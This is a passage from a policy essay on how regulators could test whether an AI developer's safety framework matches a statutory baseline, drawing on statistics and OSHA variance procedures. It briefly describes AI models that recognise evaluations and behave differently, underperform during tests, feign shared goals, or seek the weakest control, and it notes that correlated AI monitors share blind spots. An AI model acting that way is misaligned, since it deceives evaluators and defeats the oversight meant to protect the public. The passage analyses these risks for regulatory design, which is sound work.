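| Safeguards against misuse | Weaker, because a developer can also reduce misuse by limiting who gets access | A cap on how far they may fall below the baseline |
| Security of model weights | Strong for dangerous models, because nobody can recall a stolen copy | Resistance to a specified kind of attacker |
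| Incident reporting | Strong, because others can't react to an incident they don't know about | A maximum delay |
| Independent audit | Strong for having an outside check, weaker for its form | Independence, access and freedom to warn the regulator |

Four of the five respects have a strong case for a fixed minimum, so even a short list can easily become an item-by-item test. One solution is to set the fixed minimum below the baseline. A law could require incident reports within 72 hours but let a developer take up to five days if it makes up for the delay elsewhere. Nothing could make up for a delay beyond five days. This keeps some flexibility in every respect and still excludes the invented developer's 15 days.

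Each minimum should specify a purpose and let developers choose the method, as in an item-by-item test. Some minimums will still need revision. For instance, the kind of attacker that developers must protect model weights against will change as AI makes hacking easier.

### How a company could exploit the groups

The invented developer fails when testing belongs to prevention and incident reporting to outside visibility. Suppose it persuades the legislature to use different groups:

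| Group | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model's dangers | +2 (testing), -2 (incident reporting) | 0 |
| Control of the model | +1 (safeguards), 0 (weight security), 0 (audit) | +1 |

The framework now passes, although the developer hasn't changed it. The new names are plausible, since testing and incident reports both reveal dangers. With equal weights, the developer passes if and only if the grouping puts testing and reporting together, because no other combination provides the two points it needs.

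The government should therefore settle the groups, along with the rows and weights, before it sees any applications, although industry can still influence the choice during consultation. To check whether two requirements belong in the same group, the government can ask whether strength in one would help if weakness in the other caused harm. For example, other developers can't learn about an incident from tests the company ran before release, so testing and reporting belong in separate groups, even if one name could cover both.

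A developer can also keep the groups as they are and inflate the score that is hardest to check. The two extra points for resident evaluators are an obvious target, because they decide the result and depend entirely on judgment. The developer could call the evaluators a new kind of continuous audit while giving them little access to its systems. It might also claim credit for them twice, under testing and under audit. The fire safety system also counts sprinklers several times, but its experts judged their effect on each purpose separately. An AI developer should have to show each effect separately.

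A developer could also raise a weak group's score by adding easy extras. A public dashboard and a yearly safety conference might earn a point each for outside visibility, enough to offset late incident reports in the score. An official can prevent this by giving credit only for measures that reduce the harm the late reports cause. A dashboard that shows incidents within a day could qualify, but a conference held months later shouldn't.

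## How uncertainty and linked risks change the result

So far, the invented developer's scores have been exact. A real official must estimate them from test results, documents and interviews, and will sometimes get them wrong. The choice of test affects whether those mistakes lead mainly to false acceptances or false rejections. How the remaining risks are linked also matters, because a weak safeguard is more dangerous when an attacker can look for it than when harm arises by chance.

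### Why long lists cause false rejections

Suppose a framework meets every requirement of the baseline, and an official's check of each requirement has a 95% chance of passing it. If the errors are independent, the framework passes all of five checks 77% of the time and all of ten checks 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60). An official who requires a pass on all ten would therefore wrongly refuse 40% of such frameworks. To reduce that to 5%, each check would have to pass such a framework about 99.5% of the time. If the errors always occurred together, the framework would pass all ten of the original 95% checks 95% of the time.

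In return, the official gets strong protection against false acceptance. The statistician Roger Berger worked out the theory for buyers who inspect goods. His *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980), an early version of a 1982 paper, uses the example of upholstery fabric that has to meet nine standards for such things as strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The buyer tests the fabric against each standard separately and accepts it only if it passes every test.

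Let α be the highest probability that a check passes a respect that truly falls short. If a framework falls short on incident reporting, the official can't approve it unless it passes the reporting check, which happens with probability α at most. The other checks can only make approval less likely, so

probability of false acceptance ≤ α

This holds for any number of checks, whether or not their errors are independent. Statisticians call the procedure an intersection-union test, because a framework is acceptable only if it meets every requirement (the intersection) and unacceptable if it fails any of them (the union).

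Berger also showed that, under certain conditions, this test has the lowest false rejection rate for a given α among tests where a better measurement never turns a pass into a failure. Under those conditions, an official who wants fewer false rejections must get better evidence or tolerate more false acceptances.

The chance of wrongly passing a framework is often lower than the limit of α. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) points out that if a framework falls short in two respects and the checks are independent, it passes both with probability at most α². With α at 5%, that is 0.25%. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) notes that researchers could use a higher α for each check to reduce false rejections.

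The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has considered allowing a higher α for each measure when a drug must succeed on two. A migraine drug, for example, may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) calls the higher α unacceptable because it would weaken the evidence on each aspect of the disease. A calculation supports this view. If the FDA raised α from 2.5% to 15.8% for each measure, and the two results were independent, a drug with no effect on either would still succeed only 2.5% of the time, since 0.158² = 0.025. But a drug that worked very well on one and not at all on the other could succeed nearly 15.8% of the time. The AI counterpart of that drug is a developer with excellent testing and poor security, which an item-by-item test is supposed to catch.

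The FDA prefers to collect more data. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect on each of two independent measures has only a 64% chance of detecting both. A larger trial with a 90% chance on each has an 81% chance of detecting both. The agency also advises against requiring success on more than two measures unless this is clinically very important.

Berger's limit assumes that the developer gets one chance. The FDA calculates that a drug with no effect would succeed about 22% of the time if it needed to succeed on only one of ten independent measures, each with a 2.5% error rate. A developer could exploit the same effect by running ten evaluations and submitting the most favourable one. It could also resubmit an unchanged framework. If each review had a 5% chance of false acceptance, the probability that at least one of five independent reviews would approve the framework is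 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Drug regulators also make equivalence decisions when they approve generic versions of brand-name drugs. Berger and Hsu's *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* applies the theory to these cases, where the maker has to show that two products are practically equivalent. Finding no significant difference doesn't show this, because a small or careless study will often miss a difference that exists. An AI official should be equally cautious about a short evaluation that finds no dangerous capability.

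### Averaging reduces noise but not bias

An overall test uses all the scores together, so random errors partly cancel out. If each of ten scores has an independent random error with a typical size (standard error) of σ, the average has a standard error of

σ / √10 ≈ 0.32σ

which is about a third as much. The table compares the two tests for frameworks with ten requirements. The scores are in standard errors, and the official approves a framework if every measured score, or their average, is at least zero.

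| Framework's true scores | Passes item by item | Passes on average |
|---|---|---|
| +1 in all ten respects | 18% | 99.9% |
| +1 in nine, −3 in one | 0.03% | 97% |
| −0.5 in all ten | Almost never | 6% |
| −0.5 in all ten, with every measured score inflated by 1 | 2.5% | 94% |

The first framework is better than the baseline in every respect, yet the item-by-item test usually rejects it because at least one of its ten noisy scores is likely to be negative. Averaging the scores solves this problem but also lets the second framework pass, and passing it is correct only if its nine small strengths make up for its one serious weakness.

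The last row shows the effect of a bias shared by all the scores. An official who relies entirely on the developer's own evidence may overrate every part of the framework. Averaging the scores removes most of the random error but none of the bias, so the overall test's false acceptance rate rises from 6% to 94%. The item-by-item test does better, but only because random errors still give some requirements low scores. If the official measured each requirement precisely but with the same bias, every score would be +0.5 and the framework would pass both tests.

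Averages can also depend too much on whatever is easiest to count. Medical researchers often combine heart attacks, strokes and deaths into one measure because each is too rare to study alone. The FDA warns that a drug can improve this combined measure while making its most serious component worse. In a kidney trial it cites, 52% of patients' first events were doublings of a substance in the blood, and only 29% were deaths. If an AI regulator pooled all incidents, the total would be fairly precise but would mostly reflect frequent, minor harms.

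### Shared errors in AI evaluations

Some errors in AI evaluations are random. Bengio and colleagues note in their 2026 report that the results of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds they have and which tools the model can use. Researchers have questioned whether such results are reproducible. Using several independent teams would help because their random errors would tend to cancel out.

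Other errors would affect every team. The report finds that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and may then behave differently than they do in real use. In experiments, some have also performed below their ability during tests. Both problems can make a model look safer than it is. A model can also look more dangerous than it is if it uses shortcuts to do well on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. But an official can't count on these errors to cancel out.

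One study in the report shows how a whole set of benchmarks can miss a problem. Models trained to sound warmer made errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories, 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet they scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable versions. More benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the difference.

The measured strength of a safeguard also depends on how many tries attackers get. In the 2025 figures from Bengio and colleagues, attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time. If all tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would work only 6.7% of the time, since 1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. An evaluator could then correctly report that the safeguard stops 93% of attacks if each attacker gets one try, or about 50% if each gets ten. An official therefore can't compare a framework with a baseline unless the number of tries is the same.

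Developers may also use AI models to grade tests or monitor other models, and these graders and monitors can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

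When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the same company or family. A developer that uses one of its models to grade another may therefore get overly favourable results without intending to.

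More capable models don't solve the problem of shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy, and warns that people may rely more on AI oversight just as models' errors become more alike. Most of this evidence comes from questions with known answers, so it doesn't directly show how often two safety monitors would miss the same attack. It is still a good reason to test two AI graders for shared errors before treating them as independent.

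### When an attacker can choose the route

Suppose the baseline leaves two routes to the same harm, such as theft of model weights by an outsider and by an employee. Each route leads to harm with a probability of 2%. If the two are independent, the combined probability is

1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 3.96%

A developer has almost closed one route but neglected the other, so its framework leaves probabilities of 0.1% and 3.5%:

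1 − 0.999 × 0.965 = 3.60%

The framework passes an overall test because its combined risk is lower than the baseline's, but it fails an item-by-item test because one route is more dangerous.

The combined figure is the right one if harm can arise by chance along both routes, or if an attacker has to try each route exactly once. But an attacker who knows which route is easier and makes a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time under the baseline and 3.5% under the framework. The framework passes the overall test even though it makes this attacker 75% more likely to succeed.

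The result depends on how much attackers know. An attacker who chose a route at random would succeed only 1.8% of the time under the framework. But the framework becomes worse than the baseline if attackers pick the easier route more than 56% of the time, which a determined attacker can probably do by studying the company or probing its defences. Repeated attempts widen the gap. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten tries on the easier route succeeds is 30% under the framework, compared with 18% under the baseline.

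This difference between chance and choice also affects where to spend money. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) calculated how best to protect several sites on a limited budget. They found that spending against chance events should be concentrated on the sites where it has the most impact, while spending against an adversary should be spread to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. An overall test lets a developer follow the first plan, which is a mistake if its main problem is an adversary.

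*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a review of mathematical models of conflict, describes a harsher version in which the attacker wins by getting through any one weak point. The defender's best strategy is to protect every point equally, while the attacker's is to put all its resources into one point chosen at random. With ten weak points, the attacker succeeds more than half the time unless the defender has at least ten times the attacker's resources. In the model, all points are equally exposed, which is rarely true of a real company, but it still helps explain why neglecting one requirement can cancel out much of the good work done on the others.

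A weakness in one route is also easier to detect than a small difference in total risk. Telling a total risk of 3.60% from one of 3.96%, with no more than a 5% chance of error in either direction, would take about 60,000 independent trials under each set of rules. Telling 3.5% from 2% on the neglected route would take about 2,600. No regulator could run either number of trials on real thefts, but it might manage 2,600 automated attacks on a safeguard.

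### Safeguards in series

Many safeguards work in layers, so harm occurs only if all of them fail. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests and also run a filter that checks its answers. Suppose the baseline's two layers each fail for 10% of dangerous requests. If the failures are independent, both fail for

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

of requests. Another developer has better training, which fails only 2% of the time, but a poor filter that fails 40% of the time. Its combined failure rate is 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.8%, so its users are safer than under the baseline. An item-by-item test would refuse this framework because of the filter, and that would be a false rejection.

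The calculation assumes that the filter works as well on requests that get past the training as on others. This may be wrong, because a request that misleads the model may also be hard for a filter to recognise. If the filter missed more than half of these requests instead of 40%, the framework would be worse than the baseline. If it missed all of them, the combined failure rate would be 2%, twice the baseline's. An official who tested each layer separately would get the same 2% and 40% in every case, so the layers need to be tested together.

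The more safeguards there are, the more their combined failure rate depends on whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the safeguards always fail together, the combined failure rate is still 10%, and having ten gives no more protection than having one.

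Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions under which they might fail. Three of the techniques are easy to add to current systems: training a model on ratings from people, on ratings from another AI, or under the supervision of a weaker model. Five of the seven conditions could undermine all three, including the condition that a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory, and it doesn't measure how often the techniques fail together. But it does show that a long list of safeguards may contain fewer separate protections than it seems to.

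A less reliable layer can therefore be more valuable if it fails for different reasons than the other layers. Suppose a developer's training fails on 2% of dangerous requests, and the developer is choosing between two filters to add. The first misses 10% of all dangerous requests but 60% of those that get past the training, for a combined failure rate of 1.2%. The second misses 30% in both cases, for a combined rate of 0.6%. An official who scored the filters separately would prefer the first, although adding the second would leave half as much risk.

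It is hard to tell in advance which AI models will fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether models that write similarly also fail similarly, using 38 models. They used a compression program to estimate how much structure two models' writing shared, then checked how often the models gave the same wrong answers on ten other sets of questions. The pairs with the most similar writing averaged 0.167 on a scale where zero means no more shared failure than chance, while the pairs with the least similar writing averaged 0.086.

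That is a reduction of about half, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. The link was also fairly weak after Tieman and Markou adjusted for the models' ability and how similar their answers were in meaning. A regulator could use such a measure to decide which pairs of monitors to examine first, but not as proof that two monitors are independent. Buying monitors from different companies doesn't prove independence either, because models from different providers can share the same weaknesses.

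### Matching the test to the risk

These results refine the earlier rule of splitting a baseline into routes to harm. On a single route, a strong safeguard can make up for a weak one only if they fail for different reasons. Separate routes need separate tests when an attacker can choose between them. For example, a baseline route with two independent layers that fail 10% and 20% of the time has a combined failure rate of 2%. A developer could match that rate with independent layers that fail 5% and 40% of the time, but a lower rate on another route wouldn't make up for a higher rate on this one.

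This splits the mixed test's prevention group, which combined the security of model weights with testing and misuse safeguards. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, so theft is a separate route to harm. Assessing security separately wouldn't change the invented developer's result, but it would stop another developer from offsetting poor security with good filters.

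An overall test fits best when harms arise by chance, occur often enough to be counted and affect the same people. Ordinary malfunctions, such as wrong answers from a customer service model, may meet these conditions, but deliberate misuse and theft usually don't. A model that tries to get around its controls belongs with misuse and theft because, unlike a random fault, it could look for the weakest control.

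If the same AI model checks users' requests, monitors employees' access to the weights and reviews the activity of AI agents, a single blind spot could disable all three protections. An official who assumed that the protections fail independently would then underestimate the risk under any of the equivalence tests. A baseline could address this by requiring that no single failure can disable every safeguard against a severe harm. The developer would have to show this with tests that switch off or defeat each component and check whether the others still work.

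## Who decides, on what evidence, and how a finding is kept current

A law that accepts a company's own rules needs a procedure for testing the company's case and reopening it when the facts change. American workplace safety law has had one since 1971. Under section 6(d) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, an employer can get a "permanent variance", which is permission to use its own methods instead of a safety standard, if it proves to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that its workers will be as safe. An AI developer that wants its framework accepted is in a similar position, because it too is a single company that has to persuade a regulator about its own methods.

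### From application to decision

Under OSHA's *Variance Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (2024), the employer has the burden of proof. It has to show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning a probability above 50%, that its alternative protects workers at least as well as the standard.

OSHA's *Variances and other relief under section 6(d)* requires an employer applying for a variance to identify the workplaces, describe its methods and explain how they would keep workers as safe as the standard does. The employer must also tell its workers about the application by giving a copy to their representative, posting a summary where it normally posts notices, and explaining that they can ask for a hearing.

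OSHA checks that the application is complete, and then a team from several of its offices judges whether the alternative works. If the team is satisfied, OSHA publishes the application and invites comments. Affected workers, other affected employers and state agencies can also request a hearing before an administrative law judge, but must identify the statements they dispute and summarise their evidence. The head of OSHA makes the final decision and publishes it with answers to the comments. Before the final decision, OSHA can issue an interim order letting the employer start using its methods.

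An AI law could copy most of this, but it would have to define who is affected. A dangerous model could harm almost anyone, and it would be impractical to give everyone a hearing. The law could let anybody comment and reserve hearings for the developer's staff, state authorities and other developers that rely on its incident reports. Staff matter most, because they may be the only people outside management who can tell whether an application is accurate. They would need a confidential way to object.

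### A tunnel in Cleveland

On 16 July 2024, the contractor McNally/ASI Marine applied for a variance for a tunnel project in Cleveland, Ohio. Its workers sometimes have to enter a pressurised chamber behind the cutting head of a boring machine to inspect or repair it. OSHA's standard limits the pressure to 50 pounds per square inch except in emergencies, and the contractor expected to need up to 58.

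The contractor also asked to depart from three rules on decompression, the gradual return to normal pressure. It wanted to use French tables from 1992 instead of OSHA's older ones, trained attendants instead of automatic controls, and the machine's own chambers instead of a special decompression chamber.

OSHA granted the variance in *McNally Tunneling Corp./ASI Marine Southerly Tunnel and Consolidation Project* (2025). It found that the alternatives were "on the whole" as safe as the standard, and then that each of the four was at least as effective as the requirement it replaced, so the contractor passed both an overall test and an item-by-item test. On the special chamber, for instance, OSHA reasoned that workers need room to stand and move during long decompressions, and that the machine's chambers have enough room for a crew of three.

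The evidence on the French tables was good but incomplete. Workers using them on a Danish tunnel project had 6 cases of decompression illness in 7,220 decompressions, or 0.08%. A study of the tables in OSHA's standard found 60 cases in 4,168 exposures, or 1.44%. The projects differed in other ways, so the tables may not explain the whole gap. Comparing rates before and after the Danish project switched to the French tables is fairer, and that rate fell only from 0.14% to 0.08%. The Danish workers also faced pressures of at most 43 pounds per square inch, well below the 58 the variance allows.

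OSHA filled this gap with evidence from earlier variances. It had granted nine permanent variances for nearly identical methods since 2014 and knew of no injuries from the work. That record is some evidence of safety because the variances have nearly identical conditions, and the Cleveland contractor must report any recordable pressure-related injury within eight hours. An AI developer's clean record would be much weaker evidence if the developer had no duty to report incidents.

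The variance also makes the contractor's own operations manual binding, much as an equivalence decision would make a developer's safety framework binding. The contractor must investigate the root cause of each injury, tell OSHA within 15 working days about any change that affects its ability to meet the conditions, and evaluate the decompression tables when the project ends. The variance expires with the project, and another company can't take it over without OSHA's approval.

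This took more than 17 months, although an interim order let the contractor start after about a year. An AI company might release several models in that time, so a regulator would have to approve a framework that covers future models. It should also be wary of interim approval where the harm could be irreversible, because withdrawing the approval, as OSHA can do for a tunnel, would not recover stolen model weights.

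OSHA is still handling requests to exceed the same pressure limit. Its list of notices includes a May 2026 interim order for another tunnelling group. California solved the problem by writing a new standard for such work.

### What happens after a refusal

In December 2014, OSHA refused an application from Union Pacific Railroad, which wanted to use containers of liquefied petroleum gas less than the required 25 feet from an important building in Illinois. OSHA's *Denied and Withdrawn Variance Applications for 1995-2017* lists the reason as "not as protective as standard". The entry lists no extra protection to make up for the shorter distance. OSHA refused other employers' applications because they asked to be exempt from a rule without offering an alternative.

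According to Workforce Bulletin's *OSHA Publishes New Information on Its Variance Procedures*, OSHA had ever granted fewer than 30 permanent variances by about 2012, while 202 applications were refused or withdrawn between 1995 and 2010. The law-firm blog concluded that variances are nearly impossible to obtain. The figures somewhat overstate the difficulty, because at least 20 of the 202 were near-identical applications from diving companies, all withdrawn as incomplete on the same day in 2008.

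Later applicants can learn from refusals only if they can read them. OSHA didn't publish refused applications in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but its *Authorization To Open Dockets of Denied Variance Applications for Public Access* (2014) opened 24 files to the public. The next company can't learn what would have been enough from a short reason like the one in Union Pacific's case. An AI regulator should name the requirement that a framework failed and the kind of evidence that was missing, even if it has to keep technical details secret.

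Under its 2024 directive, OSHA also requires the employer to post the refusal letter at the workplace. If OSHA had not already cited the employer for a violation, it asks a local office to inspect the work within 30 days. The inspection makes sense because an application can reveal that a company is already using the methods it wants approved. An AI developer that applies to report incidents after 15 days may well be doing so already.

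### How sure the official should be

A 50% threshold treats wrongly approving and wrongly refusing a framework as equally bad. Let p be the probability that the framework protects at least as well as the baseline, A the harm from a false acceptance, and R the harm from a false rejection. Approval does less expected harm than refusal if

(1 − p) × A < p × R, which means p > A / (A + R)

If A and R are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a false acceptance does nine times as much harm as a false rejection, the threshold rises to 90%. A legislature could reasonably require stronger proof for weight security, where mistakes are irreversible, than for the format of an annual report.

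The threshold also has an odd effect on an item-by-item test. Suppose an official thinks that a framework has a 60% chance of truly matching each of five requirements, and that these chances are independent. Every requirement passes on the preponderance of the evidence, but the chance that the framework matches all five is only

0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

The official would need to be about 87% sure of each requirement to be more likely right than wrong about the whole framework, but demanding that much certainty would produce more false rejections. OSHA partly avoids the problem by asking whether the evidence as a whole makes it more likely than not that the alternative is as protective. An AI regulator could do the same by making a finding on each requirement and then asking how likely it is that all of them are right.

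### Three possible deciders for AI

A regulator could judge frameworks itself, as OSHA does with variances, or rely on outside organisations. The FRONTIER Act would license private verifiers for the largest developers, and some companies have already invited evaluators to work inside them.

| | Regulator | Licensed verifier | Resident evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The legislature | The developer, from a licensed pool | The developer |
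| Access | Whatever the law provides | Unredacted documents, staff and systems | Set by agreement |
| Main power | A binding decision | Recommendations and reports to the government | Publishing what they find |

Under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an organisation that wants a licence would have to submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it will prescribe fixes and check them, how it will keep up with new technology, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could grant the licence only after finding that the organisation is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.

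The verifier would then report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it will fix, and the verifier another seven to judge whether the planned fixes are enough. If the verifier concludes that new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, it would have to report this within seven days. A participating state attorney general could ask the Under Secretary to review redactions in the public version that seem too broad.

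A verifier would lose its licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if it lost its independence, or if its methods became obsolete. It would also lose the licence if models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored adequate recommendations. This exception would give verifiers a strong reason to document the problems they find.

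But that threat works only if somebody discovers the failure, and a weak safeguard against a rare catastrophe can go unnoticed for years. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except those over deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Because developers would choose their own verifiers, a lenient one might attract more business, as critics feared with the children's privacy programmes. Letting the Under Secretary assign verifiers would remove much of the incentive to be lenient.

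Resident evaluators can see changes as they happen. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

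OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because a bank examiner works for the government, while METR's access depends on an agreement with the company. An official who accepts resident evaluators in place of a yearly audit, as in the invented example, should therefore make their access a condition of approval and require the developer to send the evaluators' unredacted reports to the regulator. Because METR is present at both companies, a blind spot in its methods could also weaken both checks.

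The regulator should make the final decision, since only a public authority can lift a statutory duty and answer for it in court. Verifiers and resident evaluators can supply most of the evidence. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government carry out the checks itself at first, because there is no private market for them yet. That would avoid relying on untested verifiers, but the government would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

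### What outside checks cost

Homewood and colleagues describe the time and money it takes to have an outsider check whether a company follows its framework. Managers have to negotiate the review, lawyers oversee which documents the reviewer sees, and staff sit through interviews. Fees rise with the time the review takes. Some of the time and money needed is the same however small the review is, so the burden is greater for small companies.

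Security is a more serious concern, because a reviewer may learn how a company protects its model weights. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The number covers all kinds of third parties, so it doesn't measure the risk from reviewers. Companies can reduce that risk by logging which files a reviewer opens, limiting each person's access and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

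A review can also be wrong and create a false sense of security. Employees may hold back in interviews, although research on audits suggests that some tell reviewers about problems they haven't reported to senior management. No single kind of reviewer has all the necessary skills, so Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a large accounting firm, which knows how to audit procedures, with an organisation that specialises in testing AI models.

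Even the most thorough proposed review takes place only once every 12 months. That may be often enough to check whether a company has the right committees and records, but a company can replace its most capable model between reviews.

### Why findings go out of date

Suppose each new model has a 10% chance of invalidating the reasoning behind an equivalence decision, for instance because it can get around a filter that stopped earlier models. If these chances are independent, the reasoning survives six new models with a probability of only

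0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

A decision can go out of date even if the developer keeps following its framework exactly, because the developer may amend the framework or the legislature may raise the baseline.

Like SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change to its framework. The bill defines a material change as a significant one, including a change to how the developer assesses or reduces catastrophic risk, and the Under Secretary would write more detailed criteria. Neither SB 53 nor the bill requires permission for a change, so a developer could weaken a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish its justification on 31 March. This may be acceptable when the statutory baseline still applies in full, but not when the framework has replaced it.

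ARI claims that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its safety commitments over the past two years. The companies' own documents partly support this. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a severe risk in its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, dropped it in April 2025, and brought it back as harmful manipulation in its governance framework of May 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to its most capable model, so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

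xAI's removal of its two numerical release conditions in June 2026 is still the clearest example of a developer dropping a measurable limit. None of these examples involves Google, which is presumably the third company ARI has in mind. But the examples show that developers have weakened individual commitments, which is enough reason not to treat an approved framework as fixed.

### Review, renewal and withdrawal

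OSHA's rules for changing or ending a variance are a useful starting point. An employer, an affected worker or OSHA can start a modification. According to OSHA, workers must receive notice of a proposed change or revocation, and anyone who requests a hearing must briefly explain how the proposal would affect them and what they want to show.

Withdrawing a variance is slow. If an employer breaks the conditions, OSHA normally writes to it and allows 30 days for an answer, then writes again and allows another 30. After that, it publishes its intention to revoke the variance, invites comments and holds a hearing if someone requests one. But OSHA can cite the employer before this process ends for violating the original standard, which the variance had lifted only for as long as the employer met the conditions.

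An AI law should copy this last rule. The hypothetical developer could report incidents on day 15 as long as it kept its promises on testing and resident evaluators. If it dismissed the evaluators, the 72-hour deadline would apply again immediately, so the public would still have a baseline even if revoking the finding took a long time.

OSHA also has a procedure for rising baselines. An employer that can't comply with a new standard in time, for example because equipment is unavailable, can apply for a temporary variance. The employer must take all available steps to protect its workers in the meantime. The variance lasts no more than a year, with at most two extensions of 180 days each. Permanent variances can last far longer. One from 1991, on safety devices for people climbing ladders, lasted until November 2017.

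No AI framework should keep its approval for 26 years. A law could combine a fixed expiry date with reviews that particular events trigger:

| Event | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| The developer wants to weaken an approved safeguard | Approval before the change takes effect |
| A new model is much more capable | New tests of the safeguards before release |
| A serious incident occurs | Review of every requirement it calls into question |
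| The baseline rises | A short, fixed period to comply or reapply |
| Approval is about to expire | A new application with current evidence |

The FRONTIER Act includes some of these triggers. It would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident or a substantial modification to a model. Reviewing every small update would waste effort, so the regulator would need to define in advance how large a gain in capability triggers a review.

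### The problem with state programmes

A regulator can also lose track of whether a whole system of alternative rules is still equivalent. American states may run their own workplace safety programmes if these are "at least as effective" as the federal one. In 2011, the US Labor Department's inspector general found that OSHA, the federal regulator, had not determined whether state programmes met this test. By then the test had been law for four decades, and about half the states ran programmes under it.

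By 2024, OSHA required states to identify how they differed from federal procedure in at least one area, the handling of variances. Its directive gave each state programme 60 days to report whether it would use the federal procedure or a different one, and about six months to adopt whichever it chose. OSHA publishes a summary of the answers. This makes the texts much easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether workers in states with different procedures are as safe, which depends on inspections, enforcement and the kinds of work people do there.

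AI regulators could repeat this mistake by collecting amended frameworks every year without checking results. Before the first approval, they should decide which results to track, such as how often attackers get past a safeguard or how quickly the developer notices incidents. They should also collect the same figures from developers that follow the statutory baseline, so that they can compare the two groups.

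### Which test is easiest to run

An item-by-item test is easier to monitor because the official only needs to check whether each requirement still reaches the baseline. If the hypothetical developer shortened its reporting deadline to 72 hours and passed, it could later reduce its testing from +2 to +1 and its misuse safeguards from +1 to 0 without a new decision.

Under an overall test with equal weights, the developer passed with a total of +1 despite its late reports. The same two reductions would lower the total to −1, although neither takes testing or safeguards below the baseline. An official who checked only for breaches of the baseline would miss the problem, and each change might be too small to count as material. The official would therefore have to make the extra testing and safeguards binding and recalculate the total after every change.

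Testing requirement by requirement also makes appeals simpler, because nobody has to argue about how much each requirement should count. Anyone who asks OSHA for a hearing has to identify a statement they dispute and bring evidence about it. A competitor could challenge a finding that a 15-day deadline is as good as a 72-hour one in the same way.

Developers can manipulate either test. Under an item-by-item test, they will lobby over the wording of each requirement, mostly before any application and therefore in public. An overall test gives them more opportunities later, such as choosing a verifier who values their strengths highly. A mixed test limits these later opportunities to the requirements where the law allows trade-offs, but the official still has to monitor every strength the developer has used to offset a weakness.
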